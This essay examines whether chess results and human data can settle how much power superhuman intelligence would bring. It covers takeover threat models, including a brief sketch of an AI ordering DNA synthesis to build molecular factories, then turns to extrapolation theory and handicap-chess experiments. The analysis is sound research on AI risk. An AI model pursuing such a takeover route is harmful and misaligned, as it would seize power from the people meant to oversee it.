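# Why game results and human data cannot settle the returns to superhuman intelligence

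## What returns to intelligence means and who disagrees about it

Returns to intelligence are what an agent gains by being smarter when nothing else about its situation changes. The phrase comes from economics, where the marginal return to labour is the extra output that one more worker brings while land and machinery stay the same. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" One common kind of AI takeover story depends on the answer. In it, a system far more intelligent than any person begins with little beyond an internet connection and ends up more powerful than the rest of the world economy. That is plausible only if being smarter brings a very large gain in power.

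The idea is easy to write as a curve. Let c stand for an agent's cognitive ability and A for what it achieves at some task. Then

$$A = f(c), \quad \text{with resources, time and opponents unchanged},$$

and the returns to intelligence are how much A grows as c grows. Resources here are what the agent starts with. If a clever agent talks its way into a laboratory or earns a fortune on the stock market, the laboratory and the fortune belong on the A side, as things it achieved (acquiring such things is most of what a takeover would consist of). The restriction matters because intelligence and resources usually travel together. When a rich company with clever staff beats a poor company with dull staff, two things differ at once, and nobody can read f off the result.

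How one measures c also matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, defines intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is roughly the power to steer events toward outcomes one prefers, across many kinds of problem and without wasting computation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could only play chess, whereas a human engineer can look at a beehive and a beaver dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The definition is reasonable, but it can't serve as the horizontal axis of the curve. If intelligence is the power to bring about what one wants, then more of it brings about more by definition, which leaves nothing to find out. Yudkowsky grants that the definition, made for other purposes, may not suit questions about growth. So c has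 to be measured without looking at worldly success, such as by the difficulty of the problems an agent can solve and the number of subjects they cover.

Some people doubt that there is any such axis. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that intelligence has no clear definition across species, let alone a one-dimensional scale, and that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to modify one's environment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that size has no agreed scale either. It is unclear whether a very long, very thin snake is bigger than a person, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, Mozart can be ranked above a tree shrew in intelligence even if there may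 be no way to rank him against Einstein.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it limits what we can say about the shape of f. An axis that only ranks agents has no units, so we can stretch or squeeze it at will, and talk of "steep" or "gently diminishing" returns loses much of its meaning. We can still ask whether the curve goes flat, because if agents above a certain rank do no better than the agents just below them, relabelling the ranks won't change that.

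### Two neighbouring questions

People often confuse this question with how much intelligence extra computing power produces. Chess programs supply the usual data. Yudkowsky says that giving an unchanged program exponentially more computing power produces a linear gain in how many moves ahead it can search. That seems to produce a linear gain in Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. Better software can do more than better hardware. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 running at 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 running at 2.4 billion. These results don't show what an agent can do with intelligence once it has it.

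The other related question is how fast a machine could improve itself, which is Yudkowsky's main subject. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, where the growth of the reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Self-improvement would likewise die out if each unit of cognitive improvement yielded less than one further unit, and would explode if each unit quickly yielded well over one.

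But k describes how fast c grows, while f describes what c is worth, and neither determines the other. An AI might stall modestly above the best humans and still gain enormous power. Or it might reach an astonishing level within a week, with most of the increase making no practical difference. Yudkowsky's list of premises for a fast takeoff separates the two. Three of them concern growth: the AI makes major gains by doing better computer science than its makers, it does so on hardware it already has or can rent, and it keeps reinvesting until its cognitive lead over people is huge. Only the last premise concerns f. It is that such an AI can turn its lead into "tremendous real-world capabilities", starting from whatever technology people have at the time.

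The questions overlap in one place, because AI research is also a task with its own curve. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that Amodei seems to leave AI a bit above the smartest humans for five to ten years, without arguing why progress would stop there. A reply pointed to a footnote in which Amodei accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but expects a smaller effect than people imagine because intelligence has decreasing marginal returns. That is a claim about f for AI research, and it could be true there but false for, say, biology.

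The most heated forecasts of late 2026 are about how fast AI will improve. The blogger TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have both shortened their timelines, and that Christiano sees a potential takeover within six to twelve months. If they are right about the pace, it becomes more urgent to learn how much power superhuman intelligence would give, but faster progress is not evidence about the amount of power it would give.

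### Three shapes the curve could take

The dispute is about f above the human range, the span of ability among living people. All data on individuals come from within that range.

One possibility is that the curve keeps rising, though perhaps more and more slowly, as a logarithm does. If it rises fast enough, a sufficient lead in ability makes up for a poor start, and the takeover story works more or less as told. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. The rival story, in which AI spreads through the economy over decades while people stay in charge, then has a serious problem, because the regulation, habit and slow supply chains that slow the spread are further problems that a capable enough agent can work on solving.

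Another possibility is that performance has a ceiling, beyond which more intelligence brings no gain. A bright child can reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw, even if one is a superintelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, thinks intelligence itself has a ceiling. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is very nearly a sphere. Where people are already close to the ceiling, an AI could overpower them only through other advantages, such as speed, numbers, or control of systems that people had handed over to it. We would then expect AI to spread slowly, because it would mostly do what skilled people can already do, at lower cost.

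However, different tasks may have very different ceilings, so even a well-established ceiling in one task settles little about the rest. A takeover needs only one route on which returns keep rising, so anyone who relies on ceilings for reassurance has to find one on every route, including routes nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky makes the related point that some unknown possibilities will be very good investments and others terrible, and a smart agent will pick out the good ones. These arguments don't show that a route without a ceiling exists.

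The curve might also rise only until some other input runs short. Amodei's example is an air force, which gets nothing from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. In the simplest version

$$f(c) = \min\,(g(c),\, x),$$

where g(c) is what the agent's ability would allow and x is what the scarce input allows. Past the point where g(c) exceeds x, the curve is as flat as at a ceiling, and someone who only saw the flat stretch could not tell which it was. The difference appears when x changes. More planes put the extra pilots to work, whereas nothing improves on perfect play at noughts and crosses.

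In a takeover scenario, a shortage of this kind delays the AI, because it must first get laboratories, money or people's cooperation, and doing so may expose it. In a scenario where AI spreads slowly, the spread stays slow only as long as the shortage lasts. The main remaining disagreement is then whether a very intelligent agent could end the shortage by itself.

### Who expects what

Yudkowsky expects large returns. He argues that human minds have "great visible headroom" for improvement, and that attempts to bound what a smarter agent could do are unreliable because the agent can think of things its critic can't. He also suggested that if protein structure prediction could be solved by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. AlphaFold, a narrow AI system, has since largely solved that prediction problem and won its creators a Nobel Prize, but molecular nanotechnology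 has not arrived. Because AlphaFold was not an agent looking for its next step, this is stronger evidence against the protein route to nanotechnology than against the general claim of large returns.

The AI Futures Project also expects large returns. It accepts that some tasks have a ceiling but sees no reason to put that ceiling at the human level. It compares doing so to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. It expects a superintelligence to overcome other shortages too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the group's July 2026 policy scenario, which starts from a world on course for an intelligence explosion that either destroys it or leaves it under a permanent oligarchy.

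Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines can far outperform people, as they do in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they expect people to be near a ceiling already because of irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that no reasoning from the available information could remove. Their examples are forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They still say that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They also compare AI with people who have AI tools to help them, which is a higher bar than unaided people.

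Their more recent work relies more on shortages than on ceilings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, treat self-improvement as a serious possibility, and expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace.

Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He argues that other limits, such as the time experiments take, slow progress at first, but that intelligence increasingly finds ways round them. *The Adolescence of Technology* nevertheless ties worries about the survival of civilisation to this same level of AI, which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and ten to a hundred times as fast. In quality of thought, this is only a little above the human range, so the essay is less informative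 about agents far beyond it.

Kapoor and colleagues nonetheless cite Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will obliterate every obstacle between capability and impact. That seems unfair, since the essay itself lists many obstacles. Their actual disagreement seems to be about speed. Amodei expects intelligence to wear the obstacles down within years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to change at closer to their usual pace.

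### Where the data stop

Chess is a closed game: it has fixed rules, a fixed list of moves, a clear winner and unlimited replays. Such games are where people have built and measured agents far above the human range. The measurements are excellent because two programs can play a thousand games overnight and the score is beyond dispute. In the open world, meaning the physical, social and political world, an agent isn't given a list of its options, feedback comes slowly, and most actions can't be undone.

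Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the gap by comparing chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, surpassed every human at chess within a few hours. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a broadly similar cycle of practice and improvement, because mistakes on the road hurt people. The AI Futures Project quotes this comparison and answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so some of the delay reflects how little the machines learned from each hour of driving. These explanations can both be true, and the example doesn't show how much of the delay each one accounts for.

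All sides accept that machines far outplay people at chess, and the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. They disagree about how much an agent far above the human range could achieve in the open world if it started with ordinary resources. Nobody has yet watched such an agent try, so open-world data are missing for the range of intelligence in dispute.

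## Two gaps in the evidence: the wrong setting and the wrong level of ability

Missing data of this kind are a familiar problem in medicine and social policy, where researchers test a treatment on one group of people and officials then want to use it on another. External validity is the extent to which a result found in one setting or population holds in another. A standard textbook, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), lists the ways a result can fail to carry over. It uses a scheme adapted from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, which describes a study by its units (usually people), treatments, outcomes and settings, and an effect can depend on any of these.

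Their examples include a programme for drug users that worked in the countryside but not in cities, perhaps because drugs are easier to get in cities. Smaller classes may help when there is money for new classrooms and skilled teachers, but may do little when inexperienced teachers teach them in trailers. An American scheme that trained adults with intellectual disabilities and found them jobs raised earnings overall, but participants with IQs below 40 gained little or nothing. Statisticians call each of these an interaction, meaning that the size of an effect depends on another variable.

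Extrapolating from chess to a takeover comes close to changing every feature of a study at once. The units change from chess programs to a general agent, the treatment from better play at one game to better thinking about everything, the outcome from games won to power gained, and the setting from a board to the world. Shadish and colleagues observe that researchers can usually defend an extrapolation because only some of these features change. They say that they can't even construct a plausible example in which all of them change at once.

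Data on people are better evidence than game results, because they come from the open world and some of the outcomes, such as money and high office, are at least forms of power. Their main limitation is the range of ability they cover. The difference between an average person and a brilliant one is small compared with the difference in the takeover story, where the more capable agent also isn't a person. The evidence therefore has two gaps. The setting gap is the difference between closed games, where people have measured superhuman agents, and the open world. The level gap is the difference between the human range of ability and the far higher ability in question.

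A weaker generalisation probably holds despite both gaps. Shadish and colleagues prefer to count an effect as general if its direction stays the same, even when its size varies a lot, partly because a legislature usually has to pass one law that covers every town. By that standard the returns to intelligence may well be general, because greater ability helps at games and helps people in life, and the main parties to the dispute don't expect it to do harm. But the takeover story depends on the size of the effect, and an effect that is positive everywhere could be small enough to leave a superhuman agent only somewhat richer than a clever person or large enough to put it in charge of the planet.

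### The empty cell

Setting and level together give four combinations.

| | Human range | Far above the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Closed game | Rated human players | Chess programs and their like |
| Open world | Records of people's careers, earnings and influence | Empty |

AI systems that outperform people at particular open-world tasks fall between the two columns of the bottom row. The empty cell requires an agent that far exceeds people in general ability and tries to gain power with ordinary resources.

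The argument that the other cells don't settle the matter goes as follows.

1. The takeover story depends on how much an agent far above the human range would achieve in the open world, starting with ordinary resources.
2. Measurements of agents far above the human range come from closed games.
3. Measurements of what general ability achieves in the open world come from agents in or near the human range.
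4. These measurements fix the missing value only if we add an assumption about how setting and level combine.
5. The measurements can't test that assumption, and nobody has independent knowledge that establishes it.
6. Therefore game results and data on people, separately or together, don't fix the answer.

The need for an extra assumption is a matter of arithmetic. Write Y for what an agent achieves. The natural way to fill the empty cell is to start from people in the open world and add whatever superhuman ability adds in games:

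$$Y_{\text{world, super}} = Y_{\text{world, human}} + (Y_{\text{game, super}} - Y_{\text{game, human}}) + I.$$

Here I is the interaction between setting and level. If I is zero, the three filled cells give the fourth. But we can calculate I only from this same equation, which includes the unknown fourth value. Any value in the empty cell is therefore consistent with the other three, given a suitable value of I.

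The claim that setting and level of ability don't interact has two reasonable readings, which give different predictions. Suppose people score 10 in the game and 20 in the world, and superhuman agents score 40 in the game. If greater ability adds the same amount in both settings, superhuman agents would score 50 in the world. If it multiplies the score by the same factor, they would score 80. The problem is worse with real data, because game results come in Elo points and nobody has a unit for power in the world.

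We also have good reason to doubt that the interaction between setting and ability is zero. Even a child can reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses, so more ability adds nothing there, though it still helps in chess. Chess differs far more from politics than from noughts and crosses, so anyone who assumes that the step from chess to politics makes no difference has to explain why the smaller change matters so much.

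Because of these gaps, both sides have to rely on an assumption. People who argue from chess results that a superintelligence could take over assume that it would not lose most of its advantage in the open world. Others argue that a superintelligence wouldn't end up running countries, since brilliant people rarely do, but this assumes that nothing important changes above the human range of ability.

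The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, devised a test that applies to the table. They treat each observation as a point in space, with one dimension for each explanatory variable. The convex hull of the data is the region formed by shrink-wrapping these points. A question about a point inside the hull calls for interpolation, and a question about a point outside calls for extrapolation, which depends much more on the choice of model. The question of what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990 lies inside the hull, because the world has had autocracies that were otherwise like Poland. The same question about Canada in 1996 lies outside, because there have been no autocracies otherwise like Canada. Questions outside the hull are common in practice. When King and Zeng took 5,814 yearly records of countries and asked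 what would follow if every full democracy became an autocracy and the reverse, 71.6 per cent of the cases fell outside.

In the table, we can code a closed game as 0 and the open world as 1, and human ability as 0 and far higher ability as 1. The filled cells are then three corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and their convex hull is the triangle between them. The missing case is the fourth corner, (1,1), which lies outside that triangle. Predicting it is therefore extrapolation in the technical sense, even though we have seen superhuman agents and the open world separately.

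### Two curves that agree about people

The level gap can do the damage alone, without any change of setting. Let z be an ability scale on which the average person scores 0 and one standard deviation of human ability counts as 1. The scale is a stipulation, since no real test gives meaning to a score far above the human range. Suppose two people disagree about how achievement A in the open world depends on z. The first thinks it rises in a straight line. The second thinks it bends over towards a ceiling:

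$$A_1 = 10 + 2z, \qquad A_2 = 10 + 12\tanh(z/6).$$

The function tanh is almost straight near zero and then levels off at 1, so the second curve can never pass 22.

| z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Bending curve | 10.0 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 15.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 |

If ability follows a bell curve, only about one person in 740 has a z-score of 3 or more. The curves are still only half a point apart at z = 3, but they are more than twelve points apart at z = 12.

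Real data on achievement are also noisy, because luck, health and family matter. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so that ability accounts for about a fifth of the variation among people. A researcher who looked only at people with z = 3 would need about 480 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the curves apart, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Finding that many would require testing some 350,000 people. This assumes the line's slope is known in advance. If the researcher has to estimate it, the number needed more than doubles, because a slightly flatter line, with a slope of 1.95, fits the bending curve better. At z = 12, the gap between the curves is three times the noise's standard deviation, so a single agent would usually be enough to tell them apart.

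With enough people, a researcher could separate these two curves, but more people wouldn't help with every pair. Take a third curve that follows the straight line up to z = 7 and stays flat at 24 from there on. On a bell curve, the ablest of eight billion people would score a little above 6, so this curve and the straight line agree about everyone alive, and no survey of people could tell them apart. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even with an unlimited sample because the data come from the wrong places. A model's failure outside the range of the data can't be detected from those data. The remedies are to judge how plausible the model is or to collect data where the rival models disagree.

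A confidence interval would not reveal this. If the bending curve were true and a researcher fitted a straight line to a very large sample of people, the line would predict about 33 at z = 12, and the true value, 21.6, would fall far outside the narrow interval around that prediction. The interval reflects uncertainty about the slope but is calculated on the assumption that the relationship is linear. King and Zeng illustrate the problem with schooling. If one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, a linear model implies that fifty more years add $50,000.

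They also prove a general result about how far apart two models can drift. Suppose two models agree at the centre of the data, and that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At a distance d from the centre, the first can have moved by at most L₁d and the second by at most L₂d. If they moved in opposite directions, the gap between them would be

$$(L_1 + L_2)\,d.$$

So the largest possible disagreement grows in proportion to the distance. Both curves above have slopes of at most 2, so they could differ by at most 12 points at z = 3 and 48 at z = 12. They actually differ by about 0.5 and 12.4. The limit is the worst case, and two models that fit the data equally well may stay close even far from the centre. But we can't tell from the data near the centre whether they do, and King and Zeng conclude that choosing the model more carefully is futile without better data, better theory or a different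 question.

### What each assumption buys

We therefore have to rely on assumptions. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) describes all empirical research as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The two-curve example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose we knew for certain that A = 10 + 2z for everyone up to z = 3, and wanted to know A at z = 12.

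With no assumptions, A could be anything. Assuming that the curve has no sudden jumps doesn't help, because it only means that A is close to 16 when z is close to 3, and it doesn't establish whether z = 12 is close enough. If we assume that more ability never does harm, A must be at least 16. If we also assume that each extra unit of ability adds no more than the one before, A must be between 16 and 34. To get a single number, we would have to assume the whole shape of the curve, for instance that it is straight, and the two people's entire disagreement is about that shape.

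We can't justify even the full range of 16 to 34. The lower limit of 16 requires only a ranking of agents, but the upper limit of 34 requires equal units of ability, which a ranking doesn't supply. The lower limit shows only that a superhuman agent would do at least as well as a very able person, which hardly anyone denies.

People tend to dislike answers of this form. In a story that Manski calls perhaps apocryphal, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." An analyst can shift the burden of proof to get a number, by adopting an assumption that no available data could refute and promising to drop it when someone proves it wrong. The AI Futures Project's point that nothing singles out the human level as a ceiling is a fair reply to someone who puts a ceiling there. But treating it as evidence that the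 curve keeps rising would be a mistake, and so would assuming a ceiling until a superintelligence breaks through it.

Picking the simplest curve is a more respectable way to choose, but it gives at most a reason to lean towards one. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth, and the straight line does look simpler than a hyperbolic tangent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, replies that "simplicity" is vague and that there is no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. John Stuart Mill had already warned that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for all the known phenomena, and that there are probably others nobody has thought of. Manski's dismissal may go too far, because many people who study learning machines find a preference for simplicity indispensable.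 But it isn't obvious which curve that preference favours, since "performance levels off eventually" is a simple idea too.

### Physics extrapolates too

The argument so far may seem to rule out all scientific prediction, since every prediction goes beyond the data. Yet physics makes such predictions with great success. For example, engineers sent astronauts to the Moon using laws that physicists had established without going there.

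Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers like to list threats to external validity because doing so looks prudent, but rarely state the conditions under which a result would carry over because explicit assumptions attract criticism. An empty cell in a table is one such threat, so we should also ask what would justify filling it.

Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among people under 50 and by 30 points among older people. If a fifth of the people in Los Angeles are over 50, the average gain there is 14 points. If half of New Yorkers are over 50, and the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the average gain in New York will be 20 points. In general,

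$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{\text{age}} P(y \mid do(x), \text{age})\, P^*(\text{age}).$$

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there receives treatment x. The first factor on the right comes from the trial, and the second is the age distribution in New York, which anyone can look up without another trial.

The adjustment relies on the assumption that the effect at each age is the same in both places, and that assumption comes from knowledge about causes. Suppose the trial had recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers had better skills. The result needs adjusting if that is because they are older, but it should carry over unchanged if they are the same age and simply learn languages earlier. The recorded figures could be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every variable whose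 mechanism may differ between the two places. Findings can carry over if the two places share enough mechanisms, but not if every variable is marked.

The formula also shows why the level gap is so hard to close. It needs an effect for every age group in New York. If some New Yorkers were 200 years old, the trial would have no figure for them, and reweighting younger people's results could not supply one. Likewise, human data contain no figure for an agent far above the human range, and reweighting them could not supply one.

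Physicists can do better because they often know the mechanism. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, and tests on falling objects, tides and planets gave physicists strong reason to think the law also held on the way to the Moon. But physics has a famous failure much like the two curves. Newton's formula for kinetic energy agrees with Einstein's to within one per cent at a tenth of the speed of light. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the true value is more than three times what Newton's formula gives, an error nobody could have found by measuring cannonballs, which move far too slowly.

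Medicine has weaker theories that still justify some extrapolation. Shadish and colleagues note that doctors can predict much of what a new chemotherapy drug will do before anyone tests it, including hair loss, nausea and which patients it is likely to help. They add that most topics in social research have no theory that good. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, likewise treat causal mechanisms as central to what different places and times have in common.

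We more or less know such a mechanism for the returns to intelligence in chess. Stronger programs look further ahead and judge positions better, and the rules let them work out exactly where each move leads. But that mechanism relies on the rules, so it doesn't justify conclusions about settings outside chess. For the open world there are only sketches, such as Yudkowsky's of options that critics fail to foresee and Amodei's of obstacles that gradually give way. Both are plausible and could both be true, but neither includes the measurements needed to calculate what an agent at z = 12 would achieve.

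Even a partial account of the mechanism could still be useful. One could break the returns to intelligence into links: ability produces better plans, better plans succeed more often, and success brings resources for the next plan. Games offer some evidence about the first link, because programs regularly find strong moves that no person had considered. They offer much less evidence about how often a brilliant plan works when the people involved haven't agreed to any rules. Researchers could study that second link in the open world without waiting for a superintelligence, but they would need to be careful, because a mechanism can change from place to place even when the result looks the same. Shadish and colleagues imagine an insurance programme that reduces costs in nonprofit hospitals by removing middle managers, and in for-profit hospitals by cutting services to patients.

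The other option is to extrapolate in shorter steps, so that less changes each time. On the invented scale, z = 8 is a little above anyone alive. The two curves differ by 5.6 points at z = 8, and with the same noise as before, four independent observations there would distinguish the curves as well as 480 people at z = 3. AI systems slightly more capable than the best people could supply these observations long before anything at z = 12 exists, provided they worked on open-world tasks with ordinary resources. The curve could still be straight up to z = 8 and then go flat, so each step would need to be followed by another.

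## What chess with missing pieces shows about skill and resources

The measurements of superhuman chess programs take the form of Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

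In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used these ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. The computing power behind chess programs had grown exponentially for more than thirty years, and Felten thought their algorithms had improved at a similar rate. Yet the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line, by about 50 points a year. Designing better machines might follow the same pattern. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then its intelligence after time T is roughly T log T. That is barely faster than linear growth, so I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

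Felten's subject was how fast intelligence grows, but the graph also seems to hold a lesson about what intelligence is worth, namely that huge increases in thinking produce modest increases in results. Whether it does depends on the scale. Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality, and Felten took this up in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). We can replace each rating R with a strength S:

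$$S = 10^{R/400}, \qquad E_A = \frac{S_A}{S_A + S_B}.$$

The predictions are the same as before, but a gain of 50 Elo points multiplies S by 1.33, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in S. A program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every eight years.

Felten accepted that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one in this way. He defended Elo as the more natural measure because it is older than the argument about AI and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. This defence is weak because the federation drew its classes on the Elo scale, so they would be evenly spaced on it whether or not Elo measured anything deep.

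In a contest that matters, such as a bid for power, the relevant measure is the probability of winning, which follows neither scale. A player who is 2,400 points behind has odds of about one in a million. Gaining 400 points improves those odds to one in a hundred thousand, which is no practical help. The same gain takes a player from 200 points behind to 200 ahead and raises the expected score from 24 to 76 per cent. So extra skill helps most when the sides are nearly level, and how much skill a side needs to draw level depends on each side's other resources.

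Felten also expected the line to flatten soon. If a player makes an imperfect move once in a hundred and a game lasts fifty moves, about half of the player's games are perfect, and even a perfect opponent can at best draw those. The player therefore scores at least 25 per cent, which puts perfect play less than 200 points away. Research by Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would rate around 3,600. Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, was then at about 3,400. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese press report on a match in January 2025, puts it above 3,600. Ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable, but the best programs are probably near the ceiling.

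However, that is a ceiling for games in which both sides start with all their pieces.

### The price of a rook

In handicap chess, or chess at odds, the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. It is an old way to make lopsided games worth playing. It is also the best-measured exchange rate we have between skill and resources, because an organiser can take away a rook and leave everything else as it was. Let D be the stronger player's lead in Elo points and H the number of points that the missing piece is worth. The stronger player's expected score is then

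$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - D)/400}},$$

and the two sides are level when D equals H. If H were a fixed number for each piece, chess would tell us how much skill makes up for a given shortage of resources, at least in chess.

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed, and reported the results in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* titotal had a casual player's rating of about 1,100, and Stockfish's was an estimated 3,549. The Elo formula gives the weaker player one chance in 1.3 million from a level start. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops removed, each side won two games. With only a rook removed, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and needed some thirty more to get a win, a win rate of roughly 2 per cent. titotal calculated that the extra rook was worth about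 1,650 rating points, the two bishops 2,450 and the queen 2,800.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal's method was to exchange pieces. Titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, using the usual values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Exchanging all the bishops and knights makes the count 27 to 18, which raises the lead from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. It also leaves Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. A missing rook is harder to exploit because rooks are stuck in the corner during the opening, and by the time titotal could bring the extra one into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

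With so few games, nine wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent, and two in four with almost any rate. The ranking of the handicaps is still believable, and so is titotal's main point that for any level of intelligence there will be some disadvantage it can't overcome. titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, where the details of the amateur's plan don't matter because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish if given an extra queen.

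titotal's essay already hinted that H isn't a fixed number. It quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has spent years on handicap games between people and programs. Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to International Master, the title below grandmaster. He puts it at about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces so often that one more at the start makes little difference. A resource is therefore worth more to someone more skilled, which is why titotal's father could play without his queen and still beat titotal as a child, but Stockfish couldn't win without its queen against titotal as an adult.

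### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply. This is hard to improve on from a level start, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the strongest replies. Its search then gives little basis for choosing a move that sets a difficult problem over one that lets the opponent simplify. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely against any opponent and exploiting a particular one. Choosing at random with equal chances breaks even in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors.

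Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and its developers have built versions that play in this second way. Their *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes how they further trained the program's neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, on games played without a knight against an engine that imitates strong human play.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results from before and after Leela switched to a specialised network. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played ten fast games against Leela, which started without a knight. Leela still used an ordinary network then, with a setting that treats the opponent as the weaker side. Navara won six, lost two and drew two. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played fourteen fast games against the specialised network.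 He won one, lost six and drew seven. The difference is about 280 Elo points, or about 430 counting only games at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. Neither figure is precise, because there were so few games and the two players were different people, but other grandmasters who played the specialised network later did about as badly as Liang.

A controlled test comes from an independent researcher, Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*. Leela chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, and the more positions it explores, the better the replies it finds for the other side. Without a queen this does harm, because the search ends up refuting every trick that would have worked on a real opponent. Joshi's remedy was to let the search think about each of the opponent's positions for only a limited number of visits. After that it freezes the proportions in which it has tried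 the replies and keeps drawing from them, good and bad alike. Leela's own moves go on getting deeper thought. Joshi then had both versions play without a queen against the same fixed opponent, and found these win rates:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search with a fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The rules, the missing queen and the opponent are the same throughout. In the last row, a different model of the opponent adds about 450 Elo points, if we treat the win rates as scores. Nobody would have predicted this gain from Leela's rating in ordinary chess.

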